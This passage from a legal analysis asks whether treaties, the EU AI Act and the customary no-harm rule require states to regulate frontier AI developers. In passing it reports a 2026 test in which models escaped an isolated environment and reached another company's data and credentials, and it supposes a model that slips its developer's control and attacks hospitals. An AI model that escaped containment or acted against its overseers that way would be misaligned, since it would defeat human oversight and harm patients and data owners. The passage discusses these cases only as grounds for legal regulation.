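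The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months (Council of Europe, 2024). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention therefore cannot come into force before February 2027. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. No EU country had signed in its own name, so the three will probably have to come from states such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The signatories include the United States but not China.

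As of December 2026, the convention obliges no state to legislate. Signatories must not defeat its object and purpose, but a state does not do that merely by having no statute on frontier AI. Its terms still show how much the negotiating governments were willing to promise.

### What counts as a measure

Article 1(2) requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the convention. Many of the convention's other obligations also use the phrase "adopt or maintain". Under this wording, a party can comply by keeping an existing law, and the words "or other measures" mean that the measure need not be a law at all. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, by contrast, requires parties to adopt the legislative *and* other measures necessary to make certain acts criminal offences, which a state cannot do by issuing guidance.

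The explanatory report to the AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms this loose reading. Its list of possible measures includes legislation and regulation, but also "co-regulation and industry agreements to facilitate self-regulation", interpretative guidance, internal procedures and case law. According to the report, appropriate administrative measures can satisfy any reference to "measures" in the convention.

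The explanatory report acknowledges in its opening paragraphs that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still treats it as a legitimate aid to interpretation because the negotiators prepared the two texts together. A lawyer who argued that Article 1(2) requires states to pass statutes would have to explain why the same negotiators wrote a report that suggests it does not.

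State C's best reply is that the measures must be *appropriate*, and that Article 1(2) requires parties to grade them by the severity and probability of harm. An industry agreement may be an appropriate response to a chatbot that recommends films. It is harder to defend as the only response to a model that could help someone shut down hospitals. This argument has some force, but the explanatory report leaves each party to balance competing interests. At most, the argument shows that some parties could not, in practice, find an adequate measure short of binding rules.

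### The choice over private companies

The convention is weakest on private companies, which include most frontier developers. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. That covers a developer that runs a model for a ministry under contract, but only for that work. For companies' other AI activities, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose. A party may do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to companies, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and it may change that choice later.

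As of October 2026, Overheid.nl listed three such declarations. Norway will apply the chapters to private actors, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, but its declaration does not specify them.

Early drafts were stricter. According to Stoyanova, the first draft, of June 2022, covered AI activities whether public or private actors carried them out, but the negotiators dropped that wording in the July 2023 draft. Civil society groups blamed the United States and other non-members of the Council of Europe for weakening the text. That is difficult to check because the Council keeps the negotiating positions confidential. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in 2025, the secretariat told her they were not publicly accessible.

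Stoyanova concludes that the convention still imposes positive obligations on states to regulate private actors, and that the two options are hard to tell apart in practice. The explanatory report partly supports her, because it says that the obligation is binding and that a party must do more than acknowledge the risks. But the same paragraph says that the obligation "does not necessarily require additional legislation" and that parties may rely on voluntary measures. If "regulate" means using law, the text does not go as far as she suggests.

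The difference between the options is clearer if one follows it through the provisions that matter most for a frontier developer:

| Provision | Party that applies Chapters II to VI to companies | Party that takes other appropriate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8: transparency and oversight requirements | Must be in place for companies too | Must be in place for public authorities and those acting for them |
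| Article 16(1) and (2): identifying, preventing and mitigating risks; testing where appropriate | Must cover companies' systems | Need not cover companies' systems in this form |
| Article 16(4): assessing the need for a ban | Includes companies' uses | Need not include companies' uses |
| Article 24: reporting to the other parties | Required, including on private actors | Required, including on private actors |
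| Article 26: independent oversight with adequate powers | Required | Required |

A party in Norway's position comes closest to having a duty to legislate. Under Article 16(2)(g), its risk-management measures must "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before their first use and after significant changes. Published guidance can encourage testing, but a government can hardly require a private company to test anything without some legal power to do so. If the party's regulators already have that power, perhaps under a general law on product safety, an administrative order may be enough. Otherwise the party will normally need a statute. The words "where appropriate" leave it some room to deny that a given system needs testing, but that would be hard to justify for a frontier model whose developer cannot rule out that it would help a novice to make a weapon.

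Article 26 binds every party because it is in Chapter VII, outside the chapters that a party may decline to apply to companies. It requires each party to have one or more independent mechanisms to oversee compliance with the convention, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A country without a suitable body may need a law to create one. Most will not, because the explanatory report allows parties to give the task to existing bodies, or even to a unit inside a government department if it is sufficiently independent. The mechanism also oversees only the measures the party has chosen to carry out its obligations, so if a government relies on a voluntary agreement with its developers, the mechanism may have little more than that agreement to supervise.

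### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover matters of national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities related to the protection of its national security interests, whoever carries them out, though other international law still applies. According to the explanatory report, dual-use systems remain covered insofar as they serve purposes other than national security. If a developer sells the same model to an intelligence agency and to the public, the convention therefore still covers the public version.

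The exclusion for research and development matters more for frontier AI. Under Article 3(3), the convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer might train a very capable model, use it only internally, and argue that it has not made the model available. The text does not settle whether use by a company's own staff counts as making a model available. If it does not count, the convention would not cover some of the period in which loss of control could first occur.

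The OpenAI test of July 2026, in which models broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems, shows how the exception to the exclusion might work. The models reached other people's data and credentials, so the test plainly had the potential to interfere with privacy. OpenAI could answer that Article 3(3) concerns how a company *undertakes* a test, and that it believed this one was isolated. The better reading is that the exception depends on the test's real potential, whatever the company expected, because otherwise the exception would not cover the accidents for which it is most useful.

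According to the explanatory report, once a company releases a system, it should in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development. This closes part of the gap, but only after the release.

The convention covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its drafters had in mind harms such as discrimination, surveillance and manipulated elections, but the wording also covers an attack on a hospital, because it threatens patients' lives. Article 16(2)(a) fits such an attack less well. It requires risk measures to take account of a system's "context and intended use", and no developer intends its model to be used to attack hospitals. The same paragraph also refers to the severity and probability of potential impacts, so a party should not treat foreseeable misuse as irrelevant, but the drafters evidently had a narrower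 kind of product in mind.

The explanatory report mentions loss of control only briefly. It suggests that where an AI system makes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights, safeguards should, where appropriate, include operational constraints that the system cannot override. This is a sensible precaution for frontier models, but it is guidance on one article about procedural safeguards and does not require every developer to build such constraints.

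### The duty to consider a ban

Article 16(4) of the treaty requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban", or another suitable measure, on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The provision requires a party to assess whether a ban or a milder measure is needed, but only when the party itself considers a use incompatible. The explanatory report confirms that each party decides both whether a use is incompatible and which measure is needed. It recommends moratoria and bans only for unacceptable risks, after the party has looked for ways to mitigate them, and with procedures for review and possible reversal. The provision also covers only uses of AI, so a government could assess whether to ban the use of AI to score citizens' behaviour without asking whether a company should be allowed to train a more powerful model.

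Here too, the negotiators started with a stronger text. According to Stoyanova, the 2022 draft provided for outright bans on some systems, and for full or partial bans on others if no measure could mitigate an unacceptable risk. The negotiators removed both provisions early on, and she describes what remains as a procedural obligation.

The duty to consider restrictions has some force, because a party that declared a use incompatible with human rights and then refused to consider restricting it would be in breach. If the party found a ban necessary, it could not easily do nothing, because Article 16(3) requires measures that seek to ensure that adverse impacts are "adequately addressed". A ban on private conduct needs binding rules, so the party would then in effect have a duty to legislate. But that duty would arise from the party's own findings, and a government that does not want to legislate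 can foresee this before it makes them.

### What State A would have to enact

If the convention is in force and States A, B and C are all parties, State A may have to add to its criminal code and its law of negligence, depending on its declaration.

If State A chose to apply the convention's chapters to companies, its existing law would probably not be enough. Negligence law may give people in State C a claim after harm occurs, which helps with accountability under Article 9, but it does not require companies to identify or monitor risks in advance or to carry out testing before release. State A would have to introduce some requirement of that kind, by statute or under its regulators' existing powers.

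If State A chose other appropriate measures, it could negotiate commitments with its developers, have an institute evaluate their models, and designate an existing regulator as its oversight mechanism. State C could still argue that these measures are not appropriate to the severity of the risk, but it would probably lose unless the commitments were a sham or State A knew that the developer was ignoring them. State A would be in a weaker position if it took no measures and only pointed to its criminal code, although the explanatory report accepts general laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, as measures in some cases.

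If State A is a federation, it has one more way to limit its obligations. A state normally cannot use its constitution to excuse a breach, but Article 33 of the convention lets a federation reserve the right to accept obligations only in line with the division of powers between its central government and constituent states. The central government remains bound, but where the constituent states hold the power to legislate, it need only inform them of the provisions and encourage them to act.

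The convention gives the people harmed in State C little direct help. It addresses cross-border harm mainly through cooperation. Under Article 25, the parties must exchange relevant information on risks "as appropriate", including risks that have arisen in research and the private sector. So if State A's government knew that the model could help attackers, State C could complain that it received no warning. The parties settle disputes through negotiation or another peaceful means that both sides accept, and no court has automatic jurisdiction. A summary on LexBlog (2024) described the likelihood of enforcement against a party as "remote", but predicted that the forum of parties would increase public pressure on governments.

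### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers much of what the convention leaves out. As a regulation, it binds companies directly, so national parliaments don't need to turn it into domestic law. It also applies to developers outside the EU that place a model on the EU market. State A's developer may therefore have legal duties in Europe even if State A has imposed none.

Stoyanova compares the two instruments mainly through the Act's category of high-risk systems. She points out that a system used in one of the Act's listed sensitive areas, such as one that helps officials examine asylum claims, can fall outside the category if it does not pose a significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". In her view, the convention's lack of risk categories does not necessarily make it weaker. That may be right for asylum decisions, but for frontier models the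 convention is weaker, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The model's provider must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The convention contains nothing so specific. The Act's duties are legally binding, although providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

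The Act also requires EU member states to legislate. Each must lay down rules that set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for infringements, and must name the national authorities that will supervise the market. A member state that fails to do so breaches EU law even if no one has been harmed. These duties matter less for frontier developers, because the European Commission itself supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

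The duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that mainly concerned the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. The proposal sought to delay those rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but it did not postpone the frontier developers' duties.

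The Act's duties arise under EU law rather than general international law. Member states accepted the EU's power to legislate when they joined, and the Commission or another member can take a state that fails to comply to the EU's Court of Justice. State C cannot bring such a claim if it is outside the EU, and State A has no duty to copy the Act unless it is a member. The conduct of the 27 member states under the Act also does not prove a rule of customary international law, because they are carrying out EU law.

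The EU has declared that it will use the Act to apply the convention's principles to companies. Once the convention is in force, the EU could not repeal the relevant parts of the Act without replacing them, unless it first amended its declaration or left the treaty. The EU's rules would then have some protection in international law, even though no treaty required the EU to adopt them.

### The United Nations track

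The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, 78/265, by consensus in March 2024. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 states sponsored it. The resolution encourages states to develop regulatory and governance approaches for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in line with their own priorities and circumstances. It does not cover military uses.

A General Assembly resolution can be evidence of customary international law, so its wording matters. The 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, which the International Court of Justice has accepted as such evidence, sets out what every state "has the duty" to do. Resolution 78/265 instead encourages states to consider regulating AI. If governments had thought they already had a duty to regulate it, they would have had good reason to mention that duty. The consensus behind the resolution shows broad agreement that AI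 should be safe, but if anything it is evidence against a shared belief that the law obliges states to legislate.

Resolution 79/325, of August 2025, created a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue lets governments and others exchange experience and discuss cooperation. Neither body can adopt rules that bind states, and taking part in the Dialogue does not commit a government to regulate.

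A government can still use such a forum to state what it believes the law to be, and if enough governments declared a duty to legislate, their statements would count towards customary international law. The largest AI powers' positions around the UN process make that unlikely for now. In September 2025 the United States told the Security Council that it rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the scientific panel. China has called for a world organisation for AI cooperation, but a new forum would not in itself oblige states to pass laws.

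American opposition counts for more than one vote among 193. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court looked for practice that included the states whose interests were specially affected by the alleged rule. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is an obvious example of such a state. If it does not accept a duty to regulate frontier developers, it will be difficult to show that this duty already exists in customary international law.

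### Treaties that would create a duty

Several groups have proposed stronger agreements. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists, former politicians and Nobel laureates launched at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. In early December 2026 it was still only a call, with no draft treaty. Whether it would lead to a duty to legislate depends on how governments defined the limits. A promise by states not to let AI launch nuclear weapons would mainly constrain their own armed forces. A ban on releasing models that can give real help with biological weapons would restrict companies, so each party would have to impose it through domestic law, much as Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for chemical weapons.

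*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers that trained models above a set threshold of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The treaty would be conditional because states would agree on what happens if the audits show that frontier AI is too dangerous to build, without having to agree today that it is.

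This design would almost certainly create a duty to legislate. Under the rule of law, an official cannot order a company to stop training a model without legal authority, and few countries have given their safety institutes that authority. A party would therefore need a statute before the first audit. The condition is the weak point, because states that disagree about the danger now may disagree just as much about whether a test result is unacceptable, and the government whose company is in the lead would have the strongest reason to dispute it. The parties would also have to keep lowering the computing threshold as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power.

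In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement that does not rely on test results. It would cap the size of training runs from the start and place large concentrations of AI chips under international monitoring. Parties would need domestic laws to register chips and prohibit larger runs. These obligations are clearer than those of a conditional treaty, but also much more demanding, because governments would have to forgo a technology before anyone had shown that the next model was dangerous. The United States and China would both have to join for the agreement to work.

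## Does the duty to prevent harm to other states require regulating AI developers?

A state cannot avoid its duties under customary international law by declining to ratify a treaty. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, gives the example of the United States, which still has customary duties on climate change despite its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

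The no-harm rule is the customary rule most likely to help State C. It requires a state to use due diligence to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. Courts have mostly applied it to pollution. If it also covers frontier AI, State A owes State C this duty even if neither has joined an AI treaty. State C would then have to show that State A cannot meet the duty without binding rules for developers.

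### Three cases behind the rule

The duty to prevent harm to other states goes back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In its 1941 award, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious and clearly proven injury by fumes in another state. Although a private company owned the smelter, the tribunal found Canada responsible and ordered controls on the plant.

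In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known of them because it kept a close watch on the channel. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

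In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising two mills on the river between them. The Court held that Uruguay had wrongly authorised the mills before informing Argentina through the proper channels, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution by the one mill in operation. It also held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and that general international law may now require an impact assessment before a risky industrial project goes ahead.

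*Corfu Channel* protects the rights of other states in general, which helps State C. But the duty it sets out applies only when a state knows of the danger, and Albania knew about particular mines in a particular strait. *Pulp Mills* is much closer to what State C wants from State A because it requires a state to look for risks before anyone has been harmed, but the case is about the environment.

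### The 2001 articles on hazardous activities

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm are the fullest statement of what prevention involves. Under Article 3, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. Article 5 requires "legislative, administrative or other action" for this purpose. The Commission left the choice of measures to each state, but added that where private companies carry out the activity, the state must establish and apply an appropriate regulatory framework.

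Article 6 is more demanding because it requires an operator to obtain the government's permission before starting a hazardous activity or making a major change to one. It also covers activities already under way. Under Article 7, the government must base its decision on an assessment of the risk. For frontier AI, this would mean a licensing system. State A's developer would need approval for its model, and perhaps new approval for a much more capable successor. Governments cannot normally refuse a company permission to release software unless a law gives them that power, so State A would need a statute.

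The Commission's commentary cites two disputes in which a state's weak rules counted against it. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not been diligent enough in regulating the industry. The other dispute concerned the *Alabama*, a ship built by a British shipyard in 1862 for the Confederate side in the American Civil War. The ship left Britain unarmed, took on guns near the Azores and destroyed dozens of American merchant vessels. The arbitrators ruled against Britain in 1872 and criticised it for overlooking a neutral state's duty "to amend its laws when they were insufficient".

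The *Alabama* case is structured like the three-state example. A private company in one country supplied the means, other people did the damage elsewhere, and the arbitrators did not accept inadequate domestic law as an excuse. It is still a weak precedent for State C, because Britain had agreed by treaty to the rules the arbitrators applied, and those rules concerned neutrality in wartime. The shipyard was also building a warship for a belligerent, whereas a frontier developer sells a general-purpose product to millions of customers.

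A larger obstacle for State C is that the 2001 articles cover only activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission explained that the activity must itself have a physical quality, and that the harm must follow from that quality through the laws of nature, not from an intervening policy decision. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons will explode by accident, but not the risk that somebody will decide to use the weapons in a war.

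On that reasoning, the articles do not cover an attack on a hospital by a user in State B, because the harm follows from the user's decision. A loss-of-control case is more like the accidental explosion, since the danger comes from the system itself. But a model has no explosive or toxic properties, and what it does over a network is hard to describe as a physical consequence of training or releasing it.

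The Commission adopted this limit to keep the project manageable and to exclude harm from monetary and socio-economic policies, without finding that customary law ends there. The articles are also not binding. Pemmaraju (2023), formerly the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly "took note" of them. The International Law Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. State C can cite the articles as evidence of custom, but it needs other support for a duty that extends to software.

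### What the courts held about greenhouse gases

Two recent advisory opinions explain what diligence requires of a state whose companies harm other countries. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave the first in May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states. ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024) reports the Tribunal's holding that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea, and that the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must use due diligence to prevent, reduce and control this pollution. The standard is "stringent" because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high, and it can be stricter still where pollution crosses a border.

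The Tribunal also found that parties must "adopt laws and regulations" on emissions from land, from ships and through the air. This duty to legislate comes from articles of the convention that expressly require laws, and no comparable article exists for AI.

Another of the Tribunal's findings applies more easily to AI. States choose their own measures under the convention, but ITLOS (2024) held in paragraph 206 that "necessary measures should be determined objectively". If the same approach applies to AI, State A cannot defend itself merely by saying it sincerely thought voluntary testing was enough. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment*, the Tribunal also thought it unreasonable to hold a state accountable for private companies' pollution if the state had been diligent in regulating them.

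The International Court of Justice went further in July 2025 because it applied customary law. In paragraph 138 of its opinion, the Court called the standard for protecting the climate system "stringent" and required "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention". It explained in paragraph 137 that the risk is indisputably established and urgent, and that every state both contributes to it and suffers from it. A state whose AI developers pose a less certain risk would not automatically face the same standard.

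The diligence required still varies with the circumstances. In paragraph 275 the Court held that the more probable and serious the possible harm, "the more demanding the required standard of conduct". Christina Voigt, a law professor, wrote on Verfassungsblog in 2025 that the recent climate opinions have produced a comprehensive set of factors for setting the standard. The table lists the factors that apply most clearly to AI, and its last column assumes that the duty covers AI at all.

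| Factor | What the Court held | What State A would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific information | States must actively seek the information they need to assess a risk | Find out what its developers' models can do, without waiting for the companies to publish it |
| Available technology | States should use readily available means of reducing a risk, taking account of cost | Secure the use of known precautions, such as testing and protection against theft |
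| International standards | Binding and non-binding standards both count | Compare its rules with recognised AI standards, where these exist |
| Capabilities | States with greater resources must do more | Meet a high standard, since a country with frontier developers probably has money and expertise |
| Risk assessment | States must assess significant risks in advance | Make sure that someone examines a dangerous model before its release |
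| Notification | States must sometimes notify and consult the states at risk | Warn State C if it learns that a model poses a particular danger there |

State A could breach the duty to assess risks even if nobody suffered harm. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had breached this duty by building a road along a border river without first carrying out an environmental impact assessment, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

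Foster calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the 2025 opinion. In paragraph 282 the Court held that a state's rules "must regulate the conduct of public and private operators" and that the state must also monitor and enforce them. In paragraph 428 it gave the example of a state that fails to exercise due diligence by not taking "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to curb companies' emissions. Failing to legislate can therefore breach the duty.

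The Court's treatment of fossil fuels also helps State C. It said a state may fail in its duty over fossil fuel production, among other activities, and Foster infers that this extends to exports. If she is right, a state can be responsible for letting its companies supply a product that harms one country when customers burn it in another. State A's developer also supplies a product that someone else uses. The comparison is imperfect because oil is meant to be burned, whereas an attack on a hospital is a misuse of a model.

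State A also could not easily argue that a treaty on AI replaces the customary duty. Several states, including the United States, told the Court that the climate treaties displaced other rules. *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir, 2025) explains that the Court rejected this argument because the treaties did not conflict with those rules and their parties had shown no intention to exclude them. By the same reasoning, joining the Council of Europe's convention on AI would not release State A from the no-harm rule.

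### Extending the argument to AI

From these rulings State C could construct the following argument:

1. Every state must use due diligence to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states, whether or not the harm is environmental.
2. The harm that frontier models cause, or help people to cause, is of a kind that the rule covers.
3. That harm is significant, and State A could have foreseen it.
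4. Binding rules for developers would have reduced the risk, and diligence required State A to adopt them.

State A needs to defeat only one of these premises.

### Does the rule extend beyond the environment?

*Corfu Channel* suggests that the duty covers more than environmental harm, since that case concerned warships and mines. Most states in the climate proceedings relied on a general no-harm principle and said the Court had derived its environmental rule from it. The International Law Commission also defined harm to include injury to people and damage to property. It would be strange if a state had to stop a factory from killing another state's trees but could let a different business kill that other state's people.

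Nicolas Angelet argued similarly on Verfassungsblog in 2024 that human beings are entitled to the same protection as the environment, so states must act with due diligence to prevent injury to people of any nationality, wherever they are. He relied on the *Barcelona Traction* judgment of 1970, in which the International Court held that certain obligations, including those on basic human rights, are the concern of all states. The judgment only partly supports his argument. The Court's examples were aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination, and a state does not have to regulate every business that might injure a foreigner merely because all states have an interest in stopping slavery.

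The objection to a general rule is that due diligence describes how carefully a state must carry out a duty it already has, and does not create new duties. A host state must take care to protect diplomats, for example, because diplomatic law requires it. On this view, State C cannot infer a duty about AI from examples of diligence in environmental law, diplomatic law and the law on genocide. It needs a rule that covers AI, or a general rule broad enough to include it.

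The 2025 opinion does not resolve whether the duty extends beyond environmental harm. Some states argued that the duty to prevent environmental harm covered only direct damage across a border, and so did not apply to climate change. The Court rejected this without requiring proof of a separate customary rule on greenhouse gases, which suggests that an established rule can extend to a new problem. But the climate is part of the environment, and the Court referred throughout to environmental harm.

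### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments have already argued about whether the rule extends to cyberattacks. If a hacker in State B attacks State C, it is often impossible to prove that State B's government was behind him, so State C would like to hold State B responsible for failing to stop him. Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* that several existing duties overlap in cyberspace, including the *Corfu Channel* duty, the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, and duties under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. Each has its own conditions, and none depends on a new customary rule for cyberspace. Coco and de Souza Dias therefore object to an "all-or-nothing" debate in which states have no duty of diligence in cyberspace unless they have agreed to a special rule.

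*A general obligation of due diligence in international law* (EJIL: Talk!, 2024) addresses a stronger claim, that one universal obligation automatically creates duties of diligence for every kind of activity. It traces the claim to academic initiatives on cyberspace, which it says have influenced a number of governments. A government's statement is evidence of what it accepts as law, and so can help form custom, even if an academic suggested the idea. But many similar statements may reflect less independent agreement than a reader would infer from their number.

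The disagreement is about the burden of proof. Coco and de Souza Dias start from general duties and ask why cyberspace should be exempt. Sceptical governments want evidence that states have accepted a duty in this field. In 2021 the United States said it had not identified the state practice and acceptance as law needed to support a general obligation of due diligence. Britain made a similar point that year. It noted that states had included due diligence in a list of voluntary norms, agreed by a UN group of government experts in 2015, and argued that they would hardly have called it voluntary if it already bound them. Israel and New Zealand had expressed doubts in 2020.

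Other governments, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway, accept a binding duty. The African Union endorsed one in a common position in early 2024, and the EU included due diligence in a declaration on cyberspace that November. Many more states now support a binding duty than doubt it. But the doubters include the United States and Britain, where much of the frontier AI industry is based, and a court would give weight to the practice of the states most affected.

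The International Law Commission may clarify the matter. In 2024 it added due diligence in international law to its long-term programme of work. But its projects usually take years, and its conclusions would not bind states directly.

Even if the supporters prevailed completely, State C would get less than it needs. The duty that governments have accepted for cyberspace is mostly a duty to react. A state that knows, or should know, of a serious attack from its territory must take reasonable steps to end it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations, accepts a duty of due diligence but excludes a general duty to take preventive measures. This duty would require State B to disconnect the attacker once State C had reported him, but it would not obviously require State A to regulate the company that had trained the model months earlier.

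### Does digital or economic harm count?

If a court accepts that the rule covers more than the environment, it must still decide which harms count. Death, injury and property damage do, so a cyberattack that stops a hospital's ventilators causes the right kind of harm. The dispute is about cyberattacks that cause no physical harm, such as the theft of medical records or the deletion of a bank's accounts.

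The 2001 articles do not help State C here. The Commission listed industry among the interests that harm can affect, but financial loss counts only if it follows from a physical effect, as when pollution ruins a fishery. A claim based on ordinary economic competition would be even weaker. If State A's models put translators in State C out of work, State C may suffer a large loss, but international law has never treated the success of foreign industry as a wrong in itself.

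*Corfu Channel* offers a different route because it refers to other states' rights, not physical damage. The *Tallinn Manual* likewise says that serious consequences need not be physical and could include major disruption to the economy. State C would then have to name the right that the attack infringed. The obvious candidate is sovereignty, but governments disagree about it too. France holds that breaking into computer systems on its territory can by itself violate its sovereignty. Britain denies that sovereignty creates any such specific rule for cyber operations. A private hacker also cannot, strictly speaking, violate State C's sovereignty, because only states have a duty to respect it. Lawyers usually deal with this by asking whether the act would have been unlawful if State B's government had committed it.

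### Is the harm significant and foreseeable?

The International Law Commission defined "significant" harm as harm that is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It also defined risk to include a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of significant harm. A model with only a small chance of helping someone cause an epidemic could therefore meet the test, if the chance is real.

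Under the Commission's test, foreseeability depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, whatever State A's ministers believed. The Commission required states to identify hazardous activities as well as control those they already recognise. It also expected states to respond to events. For example, an earthquake may make a safe reservoir dangerous, and the state must then treat it as a hazard. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, so a government that might have called this kind of intrusion speculative in 2024 can no longer do so.

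The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, which criminals already carry out with the help of general-purpose AI, than for biological weapons. The Court based its stringent climate standard on decades of research and a scientific consensus that does not yet exist for AI. State C might invoke the precautionary principle where evidence is lacking, but it does not need to for cyberattacks.

State A has a better reply under *Corfu Channel*. It may have known in general that people misuse frontier models without knowing anything about this user, this model or this attack. The Court there refused to presume that a state knows of an unlawful act merely because it controls the territory where the act occurred. General knowledge of a danger may be enough to require regulation under the environmental rule, which requires a state to assess risky activities in advance, but it is much less likely to count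 as knowingly allowing an attack.

### Would regulation have prevented it?

State C can establish a breach without proving that a statute would have stopped the attack. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the Court held that a state that fails to use the means reasonably available to it cannot excuse itself by showing that those means would not have worked. The 2025 opinion applies the same standard to environmental harm, and requires causation for reparation but not for breach.

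However, diligence requires a measure only if it has some prospect of reducing the risk. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, State A can require the company to test it, watch for attacks and block users who misuse it. If the company publishes the model for anyone to copy, State A can act effectively only before the release. Rules in State A also achieve little if the user can obtain an equally capable model from another country, so State A has most influence when its developer is clearly ahead of the rest.

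State A's negligence law, or an agreement with the developer to test models, is unlikely to meet the standard in the climate opinions, because neither gives a public body the power to stop a release. If the no-harm rule covers frontier AI, binding rules would be the normal way to comply, because the Court insisted on legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement.

### The three-state example with physical harm

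Suppose the user in State B uses the model to shut down hospital computers in State C, and patients die. These deaths are significant harm on any definition, and State A could foresee such attacks. It had the resources to act, but it required no testing of models and had no power to stop the release. If the no-harm rule applies to technology generally, State C has a good case that State A failed to exercise due diligence.

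State A would answer that the rule does not apply generally. It could cite the physical limit in the 2001 articles, the environmental wording of every recent ruling, and the refusal of leading AI powers to accept a general duty even for cyberspace. It would add that the user's decision caused the deaths, and that State B was better placed to stop him. State B's better position would not defeat the claim, because the Court has held that several states can each be responsible for their share of the same damage. State A's other arguments are serious, and no international court has yet ruled on them. As the law stood in late 2026, State C could argue for the duty in good faith, but a careful adviser would not tell State A that it was already in breach.

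State C would have a somewhat stronger case if the developer lost control of its model and the model itself attacked the hospitals. No user in State B would then intervene between State A's territory and the harm, so the event would look more like an industrial accident. The dispute about whether the rule covers software would remain.

### The three-state example with purely digital harm

Now suppose the user copies the hospitals' patient records and publishes them. State C spends a great deal of money dealing with the consequences and its citizens lose their privacy, but no machine stops working and no patient misses treatment. The 2001 articles do not cover this, and the climate opinions are only a distant analogy. State C would have to rely on *Corfu Channel*, persuade a court that the theft infringed one of its own rights, and show that State A knowingly allowed it.

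The claim would probably fail on knowledge alone, because State A knew that people misuse models but did not know of this theft. If State C had reported the attack while it was under way and asked State A to have the developer close the user's account, State A's defence would be weaker, at least according to governments that accept a duty of diligence in cyberspace. Even then, State A could use an ordinary power to order a company to stop helping a criminal, and would not need a statute on how developers test and release their models.

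## Does the right to life require states to regulate AI developers?

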